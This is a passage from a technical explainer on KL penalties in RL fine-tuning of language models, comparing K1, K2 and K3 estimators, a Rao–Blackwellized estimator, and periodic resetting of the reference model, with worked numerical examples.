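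GRPO usually puts the K3 estimator of KL directly in the loss. On average, this gives the gradient of a forward KL computed token by token on text the policy wrote. Many experiments that describe their penalty as reverse KL may therefore have trained with something closer to forward KL. This matters for the evidence on forgetting and variety, because forward KL pulls the policy much harder towards answers it has almost stopped giving.

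This pull can be erratic. Suppose the reference gives B 50% and the policy gives it only 0.01%. The policy samples B about once in 10,000 responses, and K3 then gives it a weight of 5,000. The average update is correct for forward KL, but most batches contain no B, and the rare batch that contains it produces a huge update. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers report that the resulting noise accumulated, lowered sample quality and made training unstable.

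They corrected it by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. When the two policies are the same, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change, but its gradient does. Differentiating the ratio adds the gradient K3 would have in the reward to the gradient it has in the loss. In the example, −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20, which is the correct pull.

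Unlike K3, K2 has the wrong average value, but its gradient in the loss is right for each token when the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. K2 also worked best in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), where it gave the highest reward in training on Sudoku puzzles. That paper studied language models that do not generate text one token at a time. The software can only approximate the probability of a whole response in these models, and K3 magnifies differences exponentially.

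Of the versions that Shah and colleagues tested, K1 in the reward gave the best results. At β = 0.05, compared with K3 in the loss, it raised Qwen's accuracy by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These are relative improvements, not percentage points.

The difference may come from the strength of the penalty as well as from the correct gradient. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, K3 in the loss pulls the policy back toward it harder than K1 in the reward does at the same β, and a weaker penalty gave higher accuracy in these experiments. Comparing the two methods at equal distances from the reference would help to separate these explanations.

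### A less noisy estimate

Sampling only one token at each position wastes information, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of these probabilities. Their method still samples a response, but at each position it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions:

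$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

In the 90/10 example, this gives 0.37 whichever answer the policy samples. With longer responses, some noise remains because the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ are still sampled. Amini and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average and that its variance is never higher than K1's. They call it a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a standard technique in statistics. They also derived a matching estimator for the gradient.

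They tested it by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Results varied less between training runs than with the usual estimator, and the trained models more often achieved the best reward found at a given KL. In their measurements, K3 did not meaningfully reduce the noise and sometimes made it much worse.

DeepSeek-V4's developers chose the same kind of calculation for distillation because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. Amini and colleagues say their method requires no extra computation, but storage can be a problem at DeepSeek's scale, where each position has more than 100,000 possible tokens and each teacher may have trillions of parameters. So DeepSeek saved only each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed.

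### Resetting the reference model

Instead of removing the penalty, a developer can periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Similarly, Huang's team achieved higher accuracy in the ARMOR experiments by updating the reference.

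The formula for the best policy shows why. Each reset starts a new round from the previous result, so the effects of the reward multiply. If every round reaches its best policy, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This is the best policy for a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training of this general kind, in which each round measures its log ratio from the current policy.

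In the earlier example of questions where A is right 60% of the time, training with β = 0.2 raises the probability of A from 60% to 80%. If the reference is then reset to the trained model, a second round raises it to 92%. After ten such rounds it is 99.997%, the same as training with a fixed reference and β = 0.02. Resets gradually remove the penalty's protection against overconfidence, even though β never changes.

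Resetting the reference model also weakens the penalty's protection against forgetting, because the penalty then discourages the policy from recovering any ability it lost before the reset. The KL in the training logs returns to zero at each reset, so a run can show low values throughout and still end far from the original model. Developers can detect this drift by also measuring the KL from the original model, ideally on prompts for the abilities they want to keep.
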